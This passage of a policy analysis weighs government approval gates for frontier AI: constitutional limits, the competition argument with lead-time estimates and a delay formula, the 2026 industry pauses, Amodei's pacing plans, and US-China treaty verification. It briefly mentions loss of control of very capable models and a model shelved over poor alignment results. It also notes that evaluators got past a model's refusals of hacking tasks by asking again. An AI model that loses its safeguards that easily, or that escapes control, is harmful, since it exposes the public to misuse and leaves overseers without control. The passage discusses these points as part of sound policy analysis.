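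Supporters of government approval reply that software also does things, and that the government may regulate what it does. A federal appeals court in New York took this view in 2001, when it upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. By that reasoning, a rule about whether a model can hack a hospital regulates conduct. The argument is stronger for training and internal use than for release, because nobody outside the company receives a message. It fails if officials use the permit to control what a model may say about politics, because that would be censorship.

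Courts would also look at how much discretion officials had. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a permit system that covered large gatherings regardless of what speakers would say, but expected it to have clear standards and effective court review. Under that rule, a test of "alignment" with US interests would be hard to defend, much harder than a list of dangerous abilities and security requirements.

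A company with no right to a contract can still win a separate claim of retaliation if officials took the contract away to punish criticism. Lin's finding of retaliation rested heavily on posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology as they announced the penalties. An official who simply delayed an application without explanation would leave no such evidence. An approval law could require the office to record every contact with political appointees about a pending case, so that courts could review them.

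The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts weigh the person's interest, the chance of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the government's reasons for moving quickly. Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, partly because it could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how Claude works. The D.C. Circuit treated the government's failure to follow FASCSA procedures as harmless.

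The reply is that emergencies can't wait for hearings. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1908, when it let Chicago seize food that inspectors considered rotten and left the owner to sue afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders also take effect first, with a hearing soon after. The argument is weaker for an approval gate, because an application is rarely an emergency and there is time to hear the applicant first. But a company that has never held a permit may have a weaker legal claim to a hearing than one that loses its permit. Congress could settle this by writing a right to a hearing, and to reasons for any refusal, into the approval law.

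## Delay, and rivals who face no gate

An approval gate slows only the companies that obey it. While American developers waited for permission, developers in China could catch up, and so could an American company that hid its training runs. If the most capable models then came from developers that nobody reviews, the gate would have made the public less safe. President Trump made a short version of this argument in September 2026, when he rejected calls to slow down by saying "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted by Alberto in the newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

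The argument rests on four premises:

1. Waiting for approval delays a developer's progress by about as long as the wait lasts.
2. Rivals outside the rule are close enough behind to profit from the delay.
3. Those rivals would keep advancing at their old speed while the leader waited.
4. A rival's lead would do more harm than the reviews would prevent.

Researchers have good measurements for only one of these, the distance between the leaders and their rivals.

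### How far behind the rivals are

Most of these measurements compare closed models, which stay on the developer's servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the comparison is a rough guide to China's position. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months.

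The margins of error are wide. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. But the plausible range for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

The gap looks larger in hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and concluded that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

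Later results don't show the gap continuing to close. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was far behind the leading US models at writing exploits.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current level. The followers may need longer than that to reach today's best models. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). AISI likewise warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The comparisons also leave out whatever each side is using internally.

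Other evidence suggests a smaller lead. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post on a partisan blog, cites a ranking that put a November version of Kimi 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra, two months after Astra's release. One ranking is weak evidence against several careful tests, so four months for general ability and seven for hacking are reasonable working estimates of the lead.

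### When a delay would use up the lead

If a review happened only once, a four-month delay would use up a four-month lead, and a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of it.

Repeated reviews are worse, because each new model helps build the next. Suppose a leader produces a new model every T months and each one has to wait another D months for approval. The rival gains D months per cycle, so a lead of L months lasts for L/D cycles of T + D months each:

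time until the lead is gone = (L / D) × (T + D)

With a new model every four months, the results are:

| Wait for each model | Comparable rule or proposal | A four-month lead lasts | A seven-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's own waiting period | 38 months | 67 months |
| 30 days | The FDA's deadline for objecting to a clinical trial | 20 months | 35 months |
| 60 days | Lower end of the wait Dario Amodei wants in law | 12 months | 21 months |
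| 90 days | Upper end of that wait | 9 months | 16 months |
| 180 days | An understaffed office | 7 months | 12 months |

A 30-day review would let American companies keep their general lead for a year or more, while a six-month review could eliminate it within a year. The actual length of a review matters more than the planned length. One laboratory that applied to the select agent programme in 2019 was not approved until 2024.

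The table is pessimistic in two ways. It assumes that nothing useful happens during the wait, but officials could test checkpoints while training continued. A gate that covered only certain jobs would also leave the company free to do everything else. Suppose a company had to wait W days before using its new model to build the next one, and the new model would make that research s times faster than the old one. Staff would carry on with the old model, so the company would lose W × (1 − 1/s) days. With a 90-day wait, it would lose 30 days if the new model made research 1.5 times faster, and 60 days if it made research three times faster. The delay would be small while AI contributes little to AI research, and would grow with the danger the rule addresses.

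The table also assumes that rivals would keep their speed if the leaders slowed down. Followers can read the leaders' published methods and train on the outputs of their models, which may be why their lag has stayed at a few months. To the extent that they are copying, they would slow down too, and if they could only copy, the lead would never disappear. The strength of the competition argument depends largely on how much of China's progress relies on American models, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

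Delay has another drawback even if no rival overtakes anyone. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A gate that kept a model from defenders for 60 days would halve a four-month window. Restricting the model's use in AI research would not shorten the window, provided defenders still got access.

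### Moving a run abroad or hiding it

A company could avoid the gate by training in another country. American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, so a law that doesn't clearly cover training abroad would allow this. Congress could close most of the gap by covering any run that an American company or its affiliates carry out or pay for, wherever the chips are. The company would then have to move its ownership and staff as well as its computing, which would be hard to justify to avoid a 30-day review but easier to justify to avoid an unlimited wait.

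The rule would not cover foreign companies. They can also rent chips in other countries, so Amodei wants limits on China's remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

To hide a training run at home, a company would use fewer chips for longer. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 8,000 of the example chips a year, compared with 29 days on the full cluster. The company would finish eleven months later to avoid a review of one or two months. Secrecy makes more sense for later training, which can be small, and for internal use, which outsiders can barely see.

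### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Several companies slowed down or stopped in 2026 without a legal approval requirement, so there is some evidence of how stopping affects a company. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Six days after that run started, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, though it described the costs and delays of its stricter standards as significant.

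OpenAI's broader pause in September had no end date. The company said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month because of poor alignment results, not because of the pause.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks over the summer. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two stronger models on 9 November. By late October it had also postponed pretraining its next model. Amodei later said pretraining would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He attributed the delay to work on security and alignment, and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

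The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. At the $4.8 million a day given earlier for the example cluster, six idle weeks would cost about $200 million. Anthropic's chips were presumably not idle, since it could use them for customers or other research. In late October its prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and investors still paid $81.3 billion for its shares on 19 November, according to Freedom Bunker. That is about 400 times the estimated cost of six idle weeks.

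The delay's greater harm may be the lost lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has an interest in making his company's sacrifice look large, but its rival Google did release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. A critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented the delay as restraint. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, although the prospectus had already attributed the delay to protecting the model's weights from theft.

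In each case the company chose when to stop and what would count as fixed, so these pauses were less harmful to it than waiting for an outside office would be. They still show that a leading developer can survive a delay of two to six weeks. They also show that the first rivals to gain from a pause are likely to be American, and a national law would cover them too. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against a pause by one company or a rule in one state than against a federal rule.

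### Why companies say they can't stop alone

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause on its own. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei has described a race in which companies seldom have such a lead.

This is a collective action problem. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that stops alone loses customers and staff while the danger stays much the same. So they all continue, including those that would gladly accept a common rule.

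Anthropic's later delay shows that a company can still act alone on a small scale. But Diario TI reports that Amodei describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and drugs.

### Amodei's plans for a joint slowdown

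Companies could escape the problem by slowing down together. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for "pacing", in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that also calls for joint pacing. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then so weak that researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from them. He now thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

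His plan has three steps: place evaluators inside every frontier company, set common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He acknowledges that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is the obvious obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

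The extra year or two is hard to get without the third step. Suppose American developers are two years from a critical level of ability and Chinese developers are four to seven months behind them. If the Americans slowed down and took three years, Chinese developers who kept their speed would get there first, after 28 to 31 months, and the world would gain four to seven months instead of a year. A country that slows down alone can delay the first arrival by no more than its lead, unless its rivals depend on copying it or it can slow them by other means.

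To slow AI development without letting China overtake the United States, Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could lengthen the US lead, which waiting for government approval would then shorten.

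In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into five principles for a law, two of which bear directly on approval. Diario TI reports that government testers or licensed private ones would examine models, and that regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to limits on computation. Companies could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, for which Amodei proposed no values. The plan goes further than the draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October, under which only a judge could block a model.

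Anthropic now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. This "speed limit" would cover only one kind of internal use, and it would become an approval gate only if the agency extended the wait. If officials did nothing, the work could go ahead once the wait ended, which limits the harm a slow agency could do.

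### The case against slowing down

Trump has dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Mark Zuckerberg said companies should police themselves, without needing anyone's permission or a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei really believes frontier AI could end humanity, he has no business running Anthropic. That raises a fair question about Amodei's conduct, but it doesn't rebut his proposal, which might be right whoever made it.

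A more practical complaint is that the leading companies would write rules to suit themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race produces bad results, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and was preparing to sell shares. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, which is a stronger argument against voluntary pacing than against a gate, since a gate would give the decision to a public authority. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a start-up that makes AI video, has the opposite worry. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would control it.

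Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed pacing but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That would be a bad combination, because it would widen the gap that release-only rules already leave.

Some critics think Amodei concedes too much to the competition argument. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that this is an objection only to stopping alone, and wants Amodei to say directly whether a pause that included every relevant country would be desirable. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, which leaves more room for precautions.

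The argument that a rival's lead would be worse is strong for misuse, because a downloaded model can't be recalled and its safeguards are easy to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The argument is weaker for loss of control. If nobody can reliably control a very capable model, an American company doesn't make anyone safer by building one a few months before a rival.

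### Limits that both countries would accept

An agreement that covered the United States and China would remove most of the competition argument, if each side could check the other's compliance. In September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI, and the White House described a hotline for reporting incidents. Neither limits training. The hotline depends on each government hearing about incidents from its own companies, and no US federal law requires companies to report them.

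A shared pace would be much harder to check. To check a common waiting period, inspectors would need access to internal records in both countries showing when each company finished a model and what it then used the model for. Shared capability thresholds would need agreed tests on unreleased models, and each side would suspect the other of using the tests to learn its secrets. The first reactions were discouraging. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto.

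A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty based on computation instead. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10^24 operations and monitored smaller ones above 10^22. The limit for the ban is a hundredth of the threshold in American state laws. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, so the treaty would have banned both training runs. The example cluster would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours.

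Such a low limit would be hard to enforce. About 80 of the example chips, or ten ordinary servers, could reach 10^24 operations in a year. Inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards and check what even small groups of them were doing, including chips that companies bought before the treaty. At a limit of 10^26, a hidden run of the same length would need about 8,000 chips and be far easier to find, but the higher limit would also allow much stronger models.

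Better algorithms would erode this limit, as they would any compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a legal run could match Kimi K2.5 within two years. The MIRI team would therefore restrict some AI research as well as training. A better training method can begin with a few people and a small experiment, which inspectors could not count the way they could count chips made in a few factories.
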